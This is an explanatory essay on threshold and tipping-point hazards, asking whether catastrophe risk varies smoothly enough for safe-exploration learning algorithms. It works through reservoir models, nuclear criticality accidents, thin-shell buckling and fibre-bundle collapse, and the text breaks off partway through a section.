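# Threshold and tipping-point hazards and the assumption that catastrophe risk varies smoothly

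## What it means for catastrophe risk to be smooth

A threshold hazard is a danger that changes in kind when a quantity passes a certain value. A reservoir that rises slightly above the top of an earth dam can wash the dam away. A little more uranium in a vessel can start a chain reaction, and a modest rise in withdrawals can ruin a bank that would otherwise survive. Engineers, economists and climate scientists have each developed theories of these hazards, mostly without reference to one another.

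Several proofs that an agent (software that chooses actions and improves with experience) can learn without causing disaster assume that similar situations carry similar chances of catastrophe. Threshold hazards look like counterexamples, but whether they are depends on which quantity varies and how fast.

### Outcome and risk

Suppose an operator keeps a reservoir high overnight. The outcome has only two possible values, because by morning the dam has either held or failed. The catastrophe risk is the probability that this action, in this situation, leads to irreparable harm. If operators held a thousand similar reservoirs at the same level and twenty dams failed, the risk for each would be about 0.02. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's glossary, *AR6 SYR Annex I*, makes much the same distinction. It defines "risk" as the potential for adverse consequences, and "impacts", or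 outcomes, as the consequences of risks that have come true.

A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the outcome always involves a jump. If a dam holds at one water level and fails at another, the outcome must switch somewhere between them. That alone doesn't mean that the probability of failure jumps too.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build their model on the probability of catastrophe. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of getting through that round without catastrophe, and the product of the payoffs is its chance of getting through all of them. (A hundred rounds at 0.99 each leave a 37 per cent chance.) They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The agent never sees its payoffs. They point out that people in the real world observe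 whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was, although a close call may sometimes give a hint.

### Distance and the Lipschitz condition

Judging whether risk varies smoothly requires a way to measure how far apart two situations are. A distance measure, or metric, assigns a number to each pair of situations, which is zero if they are identical and larger the more they differ. For two reservoirs, it might be the difference in water level, or it might also include the inflow and the age of the dam. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray are close together if distance means difference in size, and they probably carry similar risks of cancer, other things being equal. If the risk rose abruptly for every spot over 3 mm, these two would carry very different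 risks despite their similar size.

Lipschitz continuity, which takes its name from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, rules that situation out. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some fixed number L exists such that, for every pair of situations x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

where d is the distance measure. L is the Lipschitz constant. On a graph, the condition means that no straight line between two points of the curve is steeper than L.

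Suppose L is 2 and holding water at level 0.40 carries a risk of 0.01. Level 0.43 is 0.03 away, so we know without trying it that the risk there is at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.07. If L is 100, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.01, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

This is a weaker property than the word "smooth" suggests. In mathematics, a smooth function usually has derivatives of every order. The safety papers mostly assume only a limit on steepness, and "smooth risk" is best read in that sense.

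### Why a learning agent needs the assumption

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying everything, which is fine as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues illustrates the danger of irreversible mistakes with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo a wrong choice.

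So the agent needs evidence about places it has not been. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the agent can collect data only inside the zone where it can already stay safe, but it must learn about what lies outside to enlarge that zone. It can use data from inside the zone to draw conclusions about the outside only if some form of continuity connects the two.

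*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses measurements of some states to certify that others are safe. Its motivating example is a Mars rover that must never enter a patch of terrain whose safety score, initially unknown, is below a minimum h. The rover starts on patches it knows to be safe and takes noisy measurements, from which it computes a cautious lower bound on a patch's score. To assess an untried patch, it subtracts L times the distance to that patch, where L is the most the score is assumed to change per unit of distance. It certifies the new patch if the result is at least h and there is a safe way there and back. If the lower bound is 0.8 and h is 0.5, the rover can certify patches up to 0.15 units away when L is 2, but only 0.003 units away when L is 100. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the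 algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a slower method, without any safety violations.

The papers apply the inequality to different functions. Murali and colleagues apply it to the safety score and the reward. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies it to movement, so that taking the same action in two similar states leads to similar states. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, apply it to the reward, which can fall without limit but only at a limited rate. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses a related condition, local generalization, under which a mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor always picks the safest action, this condition follows from Lipschitz continuity of the risk, with 2L in place of L. These are separate assumptions, and some can hold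 where others fail. For example, a reservoir's level can change gradually with the inflow even if the dam's chance of survival changes sharply with the level.

The 2019 paper calls its version of the smoothness assumption mild and naturally satisfied in most domains. That seems fair for a vehicle on open ground, but less fair at the edge of a cliff, where the same step from two spots ten centimetres apart can end on the ledge in one case and at the bottom in the other.

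Many methods need a numerical value for L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) objects to estimating it from data, because the estimate requires queries to the unknown function and those queries already have to be safe. Murali and colleagues, who assume a known L, suggest that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the quantity that rival methods require. Both points can be true, but the objection seems more important for threshold hazards, because an agent that has only seen the flat part of a curve will estimate a small L, however much data it has. The algorithms of Plaut and his co-authors avoid this problem because they work without knowing L, though the bounds on harm still grow with it.

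### Four departures from gentle variation

Risk can fail to vary gently in four ways, but only two of them break the Lipschitz condition. In every row of the table, x is a quantity such as water level, and the risk is zero until x passes a threshold θ (theta).

| Departure | Sketch | Change in risk divided by distance | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Risk is 1 everywhere above θ | Grows without limit as two points close in on θ from opposite sides | No |
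| Steep but finite rise | Risk climbs to 1 in a straight line over a width of 0.01 | Never more than 100 | Yes, with L = 100 |
| Infinite slope at a point | Risk is √(x − θ) just above θ | Grows without limit close to θ | No |
| Kink | Risk turns from flat to a slope of 2 | Never more than 2 | Yes, with L = 2 |

The square-root curve has no jump, so it is easy to miss that it fails the Lipschitz condition near θ. At a distance of 0.01 above θ, the risk is 0.1 and the ratio of risk to distance is 10. At a distance of 0.0001, the risk is 0.01 and the ratio is 100. The ratio keeps growing as the distance shrinks, so no constant L can bound it. A small enough distance still guarantees a small risk, but an agent must get a hundred times closer to θ to make the risk ten times smaller. Under a Lipschitz condition, getting ten times closer would shrink the bound on the risk by the same factor.

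A kink is the mildest of the four. It can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep a curve gets but not how suddenly its slope changes. Methods that use derivatives still have difficulty at a kink, and extending the flat part of the curve in a straight line gives wrong values beyond it.

### Thresholds, tipping points and irreversibility

People often use these three words together, and many real hazards do combine all three. They are still different properties.

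"Threshold" is the broadest term. In *appendix 1 glossary*, part of a large report on tipping points, Abrams, Lenton and colleagues (2023) define a threshold as the level at which a physical effect begins, and note that a tipping point involves a threshold but that thresholds are a much broader class. The rim of a bathtub is a threshold. Water spills when the level passes the rim and stops spilling soon after someone turns off the tap.

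*Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) defines a tipping point as a threshold beyond which change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating, with substantial and widespread effects. Feedback keeps the change going. The paper gives the example of someone leaning back on a chair. If they lean a little, the balance of forces brings the chair upright, but if they lean past the balance point, the fall continues without any further push. The definition allows tipping points to be slow or reversible. For example, the extermination of wolves in Yellowstone National Park transformed the ecosystem, and their return tipped it back.

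"Tipping point" has no settled definition. The IPCC glossary defines it as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, and doesn't mention feedback. A later Global Tipping Points report also requires self-propelling change that carries the system to an alternative stable state. Self-reinforcing feedback is worth keeping in the definition because it distinguishes a chair that keeps falling once tipped past its balance point from a bathtub that overflows once full.

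The IPCC calls a changed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. For a ten-year plan, the loss of a forest that needs eighty years to regrow is irreversible. One source of irreversibility is hysteresis, in which undoing the change in the input does not undo the change in the system, just as a person tipped out of a chair stays on the floor after the push ends.

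Harm can be irreversible without a threshold. Death is irreversible, but a driver's chance of dying rises a little with each extra kilometre per hour, and there is no particular speed at which the danger begins. The word "abrupt" can also mislead. In the tipping-point literature, it means that a system changes faster than the forces driving it. The Lipschitz condition compares two situations, regardless of how quickly one turns into the other. A small amount of extra warming might commit an ice sheet to melting over centuries, in which case the outcome would change abruptly with temperature even though the melting was slow.

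### A reservoir as a running example

A small model of an agent managing a dam quantifies these distinctions. The agent reads the water level x, which ranges from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and then either holds the water or releases some.

Holding is safe up to the level θ. Above θ, the risk of holding climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a width w:

- for x up to θ, the risk is 0;
- for x between θ and θ + w, the risk is (x − θ) / w;
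- for x above θ + w, the risk is 1.

The risk of releasing water mirrors the risk of holding it. Releasing is safe when the water level x is at or above θ. Below θ, a release is unnecessary and may flood people downstream, with a risk of (θ − x) / w that reaches 1 at θ − w. This could describe a dry season, when more people go out on the riverbed as the water falls. The symmetry is artificial, but it ensures that neither action is safe at every level. In Liaw and Plaut's model, by contrast, the agent can always abstain without penalty or risk. At every water level, at least one of the dam manager's actions is safe, so a manager who knew θ would hold below it and release above it.

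The steepest slope in the model is 1/w, so L = 1/w. With θ = 0.5 and w = 0.5, L is 2. Holding the reservoir at 0.51 of its capacity then carries a 0.02 risk of dam failure, holding it at 0.60 carries a risk of 0.2, and failure is certain only when the reservoir is full. If w is 0.01 instead, L is 100. The risk is then 0.5 at 0.505 of capacity, and failure is certain at 0.51.

L means little without its units, because the same dam has a different L when depth is measured in different units. If a full reservoir is 50 metres deep, a width of 0.01 of the full depth is half a metre, and L = 100 per full reservoir is the same steepness as L = 2 per metre.

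Both versions of the reservoir satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but an agent can still underestimate the risk if it has the wrong constant. Suppose it believes L is 2 when the true value is 100. It knows that holding at 0.50 is safe, so it infers that the risk at 0.51 is at most 0.02, when the true risk is 1. An agent with the right constant avoids this mistake, but to be sure its risk stays within 0.02, it can go only 0.0002 above the known safe level, or one centimetre in the 50-metre reservoir.

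As w shrinks, L grows without limit, but the rise becomes a true jump, for which no L exists, only at w = 0. This leaves open whether real hazards are jumps or only steep, and whether the difference matters to an agent that has to act near them. Measurement alone cannot answer the first question, because any finite set of exact risk values at different levels fits some finite L, so one has to look at the mechanism of each hazard.

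## Nuclear criticality and self-sustaining growth

Physicists understand nuclear chain reactions well enough to calculate which quantities jump and which only rise steeply. The fuel is uranium or plutonium, whose nuclei can split when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons, some of which may split other nuclei. The rest escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

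### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook, gives the example of 100 neutrons in a reactor with k = 0.6. The next three generations have 60, 36 and 22 neutrons, and the chain reaction ends after about ten generations.

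If each generation of neutrons is on average k times as large as the last, the average population after n generations is the starting number times kⁿ. Over a thousand generations, the average population falls to about 0.004 per cent of its original size at k = 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold at k = 1.01. Physicists call a system subcritical below k = 1, critical at 1 and supercritical above it. A single number can describe a whole tank or reactor because the neutrons can settle into a spatial pattern that each generation repeats with k times as many neutrons, as *Limit theorems for the neutron transport equation* (2024) explains.

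k depends on the amount of fuel, its shape and its surroundings. A thin layer loses more neutrons through its surface than a compact lump of the same volume, and water or a human body nearby can reflect some of them back. None of these relationships has a jump in it, and a little more fuel makes k a little larger. The threshold comes from repetition, because multiplying by k thousands of times turns a tiny difference from 1 into either extinction or enormous growth.

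Power reactors run at k = 1 for months, behind shielding and with control rods that absorb neutrons, so reaching k = 1 is not dangerous in itself. A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction, often with people standing next to it.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

If a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, a thousand generations pass in a tenth of a second, which is too fast for any operator to respond. Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons, called delayed neutrons, arrive late. In uranium-235, these are about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons, and they come from the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, which emit them with half-lives of between a quarter of a second and nearly a minute. The other neutrons are called prompt neutrons.

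When k is 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone would give a multiplication factor of only about 0.9945, so the chain reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. When k is about 1.0076, the prompt neutrons alone give a factor of about 1.001, and the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast the reaction grows.

Engineers measure the excess as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, which is nearly the same as k − 1 when k is close to 1. They describe the speed of growth by the period T, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Typical textbook constants are a delayed fraction β of 0.0065, a decay constant λ of 0.08 per second for the fragments, and a generation time Λ of 0.0001 seconds. Well below β, the delayed neutrons set the period:

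T ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ) = (0.0065 − 0.001)/(0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 70 seconds

Well above β, the prompt neutrons set it:

T ≈ Λ/(ρ − β) = 0.0001/(0.0075 − 0.0065) = 0.1 seconds

So a change in k of less than 0.7 per cent makes growth about 700 times faster. Power rises by about 1.5 per cent in one second before the change, and more than 20,000-fold after it. Without delayed neutrons, even a reactivity of 0.001 would give a period of 0.1 seconds. An example in training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses a reactivity of 0.012 and treats every neutron as prompt. Power would then multiply by about 7 × 10⁸⁶ in a second. In real fuel, heat would stop the reaction before power rose that far.

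The point at which ρ equals β is called prompt criticality, and engineers call that amount of reactivity one dollar. It looks like a cliff edge, but the two formulas above exaggerate it because both break down near β. A fuller equation, which treats all the delayed neutrons as a single group, covers both sides:

ρ = Λ/T + β/(1 + λT)

| Reactivity | In dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 69 seconds |
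| 0.005 | 0.77 | 3.8 seconds |
| 0.006 | 0.92 | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.0065 | 1.00 | 0.45 seconds |
| 0.007 | 1.08 | 0.17 seconds |
| 0.0075 | 1.15 | 0.10 seconds |

Prompt criticality occurs at one dollar of reactivity. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook notes that it "does not signal a dramatic change in neutron behavior", although a reactor even approaching that point is likely to suffer damage. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) compares experimental bursts of power, or excursions, in tanks of dissolved fuel. It finds no significant difference between the power histories of an excursion whose reactivity peaks at 0.90 dollars and one that peaks at 1.10. Both begin with a sharp spike, followed by weaker ones every 10 to 20 seconds.

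The growth rate, 1/T, is therefore Lipschitz continuous, but its slope increases about 800-fold, from about 12 per second per unit of reactivity near k = 1 towards 10,000 above prompt criticality. Extrapolating linearly from the slope near k = 1 gives a period of about 11 seconds at a reactivity of 0.0075, but the true period is 0.1 seconds.

The margin between criticality (k = 1) and prompt criticality can also be physically small. In a wide, shallow tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge in 1956, it was about 1 mm of depth. A falling safety sheet, meant to stop the reaction, apparently set off waves that carried the solution past both points. Thick shielding protected the staff.

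### The chance that a chain never ends

The value of k is an average, and what happens to individual neutrons varies by chance. *Neutron fluctuations* (2015) notes that a neutron population can die out by chance even when k is above 1. David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam studied this in 1944 using what mathematicians now call a branching process. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, they had rediscovered a model that Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised for the survival of family lines, with neutrons in place of sons.

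In the simplest version, each neutron produces either two new neutrons or none. For the average to be k, the probability of two must be k/2. Let q be the probability that a chain started by one neutron eventually dies out. Either the first neutron produces nothing, or it produces two and both of their chains die out, so

q = (1 − k/2) + (k/2)q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (2 − k)/k. The first is the right one up to k = 1, where every chain dies out. Above k = 1 the second applies, so the probability of an endless chain is

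1 − q = 2(k − 1)/k

At k = 1.01, the probability that the chain survives is only about 0.02. This probability is zero up to k = 1 and then rises with an initial slope of 2, so it has a kink but no jump, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 2. More detailed physical models show a similar threshold. *Branching exponential flights* (2012) models neutrons that travel through a slab and can leak out of its sides. The survival probability is zero up to a critical thickness and positive beyond it.

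The expected size of the chain is much more sensitive to k near 1. When k is below 1, a chain started by one neutron contains an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including the first. This average is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. It grows without limit as k approaches 1, so no Lipschitz constant bounds its rate of change. At k = 1, every chain still dies out, but the average size is infinite because a few chains grow extremely large before they end.

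A real vessel rarely contains just one neutron. If 1,000 neutrons each start a chain independently, the probability that at least one chain never ends is 1 − ((2 − k)/k)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| k | Starting with one neutron | Starting with 1,000 neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| 1.001 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 1.002 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| 1.005 | 0.01 | more than 0.9999 |

The second curve is still continuous, but it is nearly a step, because its slope just above k = 1 is 2,000 instead of 2. Each neutron follows the same physics in both columns, so the Lipschitz constant depends on how many neutrons are present, which k does not measure. *Computing Least Fixed Points of Probabilistic Systems of Polynomials* (2009) makes the same point about a ball of plutonium in which hundreds of nuclei split spontaneously every second. A chain reaction is likely there even when the extinction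 probability for a single neutron is only slightly below 1.

An endless chain reaction is an idealisation. In a real tank, the reaction heats the liquid, which expands and fills with tiny gas bubbles, and these changes lower k. The branching model gives the chance that a large excursion starts, but the excursion's size depends on how far k has risen and how quickly these effects lower it again.

### Los Alamos, 1958

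On 30 December 1958, an operator at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico switched on the stirrer in a steel tank one metre wide. The tank was in a plant that recovered plutonium from waste, and it normally held very dilute solutions. According to the reconstruction that McLaughlin and colleagues report, workers had washed plutonium-rich solids into it during the annual inventory. About 3.1 kg of plutonium had collected in an oily layer floating on a watery one.

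The layer was 203 mm thick and would have become critical at 210 mm. It was about five dollars short of criticality. For plutonium, a dollar is only about 0.002 in reactivity, so k was roughly 0.99. The stirrer pushed liquid up the tank wall, thickening the layer in the middle without adding plutonium, and the system probably became critical within about a second. Continued stirring then mixed the two layers, diluted the plutonium and made the tank permanently subcritical, all within about three seconds.

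In that time about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ nuclei split. The operator, looking into the tank through a sight glass, received an estimated 12,000 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the upper body and died 36 hours later. Two others received 134 and 53 rem and apparently suffered no ill effects. The tank shifted about 10 mm on its supports but was not damaged.

A measure of distance based only on the tank's contents would show zero distance between the moments before and after the stirrer started, because the tank held the same material at both times. The multiplication factor k would differ between those moments because it depends on the material's shape as well as its quantity.

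The tank's good record had also been misleading. The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the area about a month earlier. The laboratory was planning to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes, and it considered its existing procedures acceptable for another six to eight months because they had worked for more than seven years. A later U.S. Department of Energy standard reports that the tank should have held only 0.125 kg of plutonium, and that solids had built up gradually over the plant's seven and a half years of operation. This buildup had moved the tank closer to the criticality threshold without causing an accident.

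### Tokaimura, 1999

At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, three workers for the company JCO were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The limit was 2.4 kg of uranium per batch, and the licensed procedure was to mix the product in tall, narrow columns, from which many neutrons escape. The columns drained only about 10 cm above the floor, which made filling containers awkward. The workers instead poured the solution by hand into a wider precipitation tank, which was easier to empty and had a stirrer.

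They poured four batches on 29 September 1999 and two more the next morning. Around 10:35, when they had almost finished pouring the seventh, the radiation alarms went off. The tank then held about 45 litres, an amount that would have been far subcritical in the columns. The seventh batch was unusual only in coming after the other six, which had gone in without any visible sign of danger.

The reaction started with a large spike and then settled at a lower level for almost 20 hours. It stopped only after teams drained the water from a cooling jacket around the tank. The water had been reflecting neutrons back into the solution. The teams then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from restarting. About 2.5 × 10¹⁸ nuclei split in total. The worker holding the funnel died after 82 days and the one pouring the solution after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few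 metres away, spent almost three months in hospital.

About 200 people living within 350 metres had to leave their homes. None received more than 25 millisieverts (2.5 rem), and about 90 per cent received less than 5 millisieverts. The licence agreement stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event, so the plant had no alarm designed for one and had to borrow neutron detectors from nearby facilities.

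In both accidents the physical change was reversible, but the harm to the people nearby was not. The chain reaction died away once k fell below 1, and the vessels survived.

### What the accident record taught

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 accidents, not counting those at large power reactors. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where staff meant to approach or reach criticality, and killed 12 people. The other 22 happened in processing plants, where nobody meant to approach it, and killed nine. All but one of those 22 involved liquids or slurries, which flow, collect in unexpected places and take the shape of their container.

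Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one processing accident a year. The rate later fell to about one a decade. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a white paper by criticality specialists on the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, dates the last reported accident anywhere to 1999.

The review's first practical lesson is to avoid vessels whose shape allows criticality wherever concentrated solutions might end up. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used such vessels almost everywhere to maximise production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of these vessels. A sufficiently narrow pipe stays subcritical under every condition its designers anticipate, so a worker who misreads a log or pours an extra batch is much less likely to cause an accident.

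This protection can weaken. At Novosibirsk in 1997, two supposedly safe flat tanks had bulged over the years, by an average of 17 per cent where deposits had formed, and a uranium crust had built up inside. They went critical six times in just over a day, though nobody received a significant radiation dose.

Every processing accident had several causes, and equipment failure alone caused none of them. People's actions were the main cause in every case, but the review also finds supervisors, senior managers and regulators partly responsible each time. It recommends written instructions, regular checks for fissile material building up in pipes and vessels, equipment that is easy to use correctly, and rules that encourage staff to report mistakes. Training should cover why the limits exist, so that workers recognise abnormal conditions. Alarms and immediate evacuation saved lives because most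 accidents continued after the first burst.

### A warning before k reaches 1

Criticality has one great advantage over many other thresholds, which is that a subcritical system can reveal how close it is. If a source emits neutrons steadily, each one starts a chain that dies out, and these chains overlap. The total settles at the source's output times M, where

M = 1/(1 − k)

The formula for M is the same as the one for the expected size of a chain. M is useful as a warning because it grows without limit as k approaches 1, from 2.5 at k = 0.6 to about 71 at k = 0.986. Operators usually plot 1/M, which is easier to extrapolate because it falls to zero at criticality.

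In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy handbook, an operator pulls the control rods out of a reactor two inches at a time. The neutron detector starts at 50 counts per second and rises to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and then 500 at twelve inches. Dividing 50 by each count gives a ratio that falls to 0.1 at twelve inches. By extending the curve of these ratios to zero, the operator can predict, before reaching that point, that the reactor will become critical at about 13 inches.

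The extrapolation can be unsafe. According to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, the plot is usually curved, and some curves overestimate the amount of material needed for criticality. The neutron count also takes time to settle after each step, typically a minute or two, and longer near k = 1. At Los Alamos the stirrer took the tank from subcritical to critical in about a second, so nobody could have used this method to stop in time.

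The warning also depends on having enough neutrons to count. After a long shutdown, a reactor may contain so few that its instruments do not detect them. According to the handbook, with no added neutron source, operators could withdraw the rods past criticality without noticing, and power could be rising uncontrollably by the time the instruments detect it.

An accident on 2 January 1958 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, shows how people can lose a warning they already have. A trained team was measuring criticality in a large vessel of solution using a neutron source, a detector and 1/M plots. After the experiment, they drained some of the solution and judged the rest to be highly subcritical. To avoid the tedium of draining the rest, they removed the source, unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour the solution out by hand. The solution changed shape, the three people carrying the vessel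 reflected neutrons back into it, and the solution went past prompt criticality. All three died within six days, and a colleague standing 2.5 metres away survived with lasting injuries.

Removing the source probably made the burst worse. When few neutrons are present, the probability of starting a lasting chain reaction rises gradually with k, as in the one-neutron column of the table above. k can then rise well above 1 before a chain reaction takes hold, which makes the first spike larger. The French CRAC experiments with uranium solutions confirmed this by comparing runs with and without a source. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore suggest putting a strong neutron source inside any vessel of unsafe shape that a plant must use, if its solution is normally too dilute to become critical and emits few neutrons of its own. The source would make the probability of a lasting chain reaction rise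 more steeply just above k = 1 but would make the accident smaller.

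## Structural failure and sensitivity to small flaws

A slender or thin-walled structure has a threshold because of its geometry, not because of multiplying by k thousands of times as in a chain reaction. The structure can give way while its material is still far from breaking.

### Buckling of a column

A plastic ruler standing on end stays straight under a light push from above, and then suddenly bows sideways as the push grows. Engineers call this buckling. In 1744 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which it happens. For a straight column whose ends are free to rotate, the load is

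P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length of the column, and I measures how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. The breaking strength of the material does not appear in the formula.

A steel rod 1 metre long and 10 mm thick buckles at about 970 newtons, the weight of a 99 kg person. This figure uses a Young's modulus (E) of about 2 × 10¹¹ newtons per square metre and a second moment of area (I) of 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ m⁴. If the rod could not bend, it would take about 20,000 newtons to squash it permanently. Doubling the rod's length cuts its buckling load to a quarter.

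Real rods are never quite straight. If the middle of the rod starts off-centre by δ₀, a load W increases that to about δ₀/(1 − W/P), where P is Euler's load. A 1 mm bow becomes 2 mm at half of Euler's load and 10 mm at 90 per cent of it. The formula has the same form as the one for neutrons in a subcritical tank, and the growing bow gives the same kind of warning.

With an initial bow of 1 mm, a tenth of its thickness, the rod still carries about 96 per cent of Euler's load before the steel starts to yield (deform permanently). The bow weakens the rod so little because a column that has begun to bend can still hold up its load.

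### Why thin shells fail early

A shell is a thin curved wall, such as the side of a drinks can or a rocket's fuel tank. For a cylinder squeezed from end to end, classical theory predicts buckling at a stress of about 0.605 Et/r, where E is the material's Young's modulus, t is the wall thickness and r is the radius. From the late 1920s, engineers testing shells for aircraft found that this prediction was badly wrong. NASA's design guide *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that some cylinders buckled at only 10 per cent of the theoretical load. Results also varied widely between nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher.

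A curved wall is stiff because denting it stretches or compresses it as well as bending it. Once a dent forms, that part of the wall loses the curvature that made it stiff, and the shell can carry much less load. Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a cylinder can settle into several such dented states at loads well below the classical buckling load. A small dent from manufacturing can push the shell into one of these states before it reaches the classical load.

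### Koiter's law

Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, developed a general theory of this in his 1945 thesis at Delft. He wrote the thesis in Dutch, and according to *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures* (2015), most researchers were still unaware of it in the early 1960s.

Let λ be the load as a fraction of the ideal buckling load, a the depth of the buckle and ξ (xi) the depth of the initial flaw, both measured in wall thicknesses. For a structure that can buckle equally well in either direction, the forces near the ideal load balance when

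(1 − λ)a + ba³ = λξ

The number b depends on the shape of the structure. It is positive for a column, which keeps its strength after buckling, and negative for a structure that loses strength. When b is negative, the left side rises as the buckle deepens, reaches a maximum of 2(1 − λ)^(3/2) / (3√3·√(−b)), and then falls. If λξ exceeds that maximum, the structure has no nearby position in which the forces balance, and it collapses. The greatest load it can carry is therefore the one that makes the two equal:

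(1 − λ)^(3/2) = (3√3/2)·√(−b)·ξ·λ

With b = −1 and a flaw one hundredth of the wall thickness, λ is about 0.92, so the flaw reduces the strength by about 8 per cent. For small flaws, the loss is roughly proportional to ξ^(2/3). NASA also gives Koiter's formula for a compressed cylinder with ring-shaped ripples, in which the loss initially grows with the square root of the flaw's size.

| Flaw, in wall thicknesses | Strength lost under the general law, b = −1 | Strength lost by a rippled cylinder |
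|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 39% |

Under the general law, the ratio of strength loss to flaw size is about 3 in the bottom row and 41 in the top row, and it grows without limit as the flaw size approaches zero. The curve of strength against flaw size is therefore infinitely steep at ξ = 0. Like the square-root curve in the first section, it is continuous there but not Lipschitz.

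The slope is infinite only for a perfect shape. For flaws larger than 0.01 wall thicknesses, the loss never grows faster than about 5.2 per wall thickness of flaw, so the strength is Lipschitz there with L = 5.2. But the classical calculation starts from the perfect shape, where the assumption that a small flaw makes a small difference is least reliable. If better manufacturing makes the flaw ten times smaller, the loss becomes only about four and a half times smaller.

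Koiter's law holds only for small flaws, and real ones can be large. On a rocket tank section 8.4 metres across, the wall bent inwards along the welds by about 23 mm, about ten times the 2.3 mm thickness of the skin between them. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) finds that the deepest dent controls the strength of hemispherical shells with many dents, so two shells with the same average roughness can have quite different strengths.

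### Designing shells around their flaws

Since theory could not say how strong a real shell would be, engineers multiplied the theoretical load by a fraction taken from tests, called the knockdown factor. NASA's formula for compressed cylinders is

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t)/16

The factor is 0.58 for a cylinder whose radius is 100 times its wall thickness, and 0.32 for one whose radius is 500 times the thickness. The curve follows the lower edge of the results from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960.

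Those old cylinders were often poorly made. In high-precision tests, cylinders commonly reach 70 to 90 per cent of the theoretical load, so a modern rocket designed with the formula can be heavier than it needs to be. Engineers can now measure a shell's flaws and include them in a computer simulation, which generally predicts the buckling load to within about 5 per cent. This approach reduced the mass of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket booster casings, and a full-scale buckling test supported the calculation.

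Even so, knockdown factors remain the standard method, as *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) notes. Much current work treats a shell's strength as uncertain and tries to tie the factor to a stated probability of failure. In *A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction*, Dutta, De and colleagues (2026) object that the fixed factors for cones ignore fabrication quality and the designer's desired reliability. They trained a neural network on 133 tests of plastic cones, penalising any prediction above the theoretical maximum, and obtained less cautious factors for a chosen level of reliability. *Defect-Defect Interactions in the Buckling of Imperfect Spherical Shells* (2023) reports that random dent sizes produce a continuous spread of strengths, so the probability of failure can rise gradually with the load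 even though each shell fails at a single load.

### Progressive collapse

In a progressive collapse, one part fails, its load shifts to neighbouring parts, and some of them fail in turn.

The simplest model is a bundle of fibres hanging side by side between two rigid bars. Frederick Peirce introduced it to study the strength of cotton yarn, according to *Introduction to Critical Phenomena through the Fiber Bundle Model of Fracture* (2018). Suppose there are ten fibres, and the intact ones always share the load equally. The weakest snaps if it carries more than 1 newton, the next if it carries more than 2, and so on up to 10.

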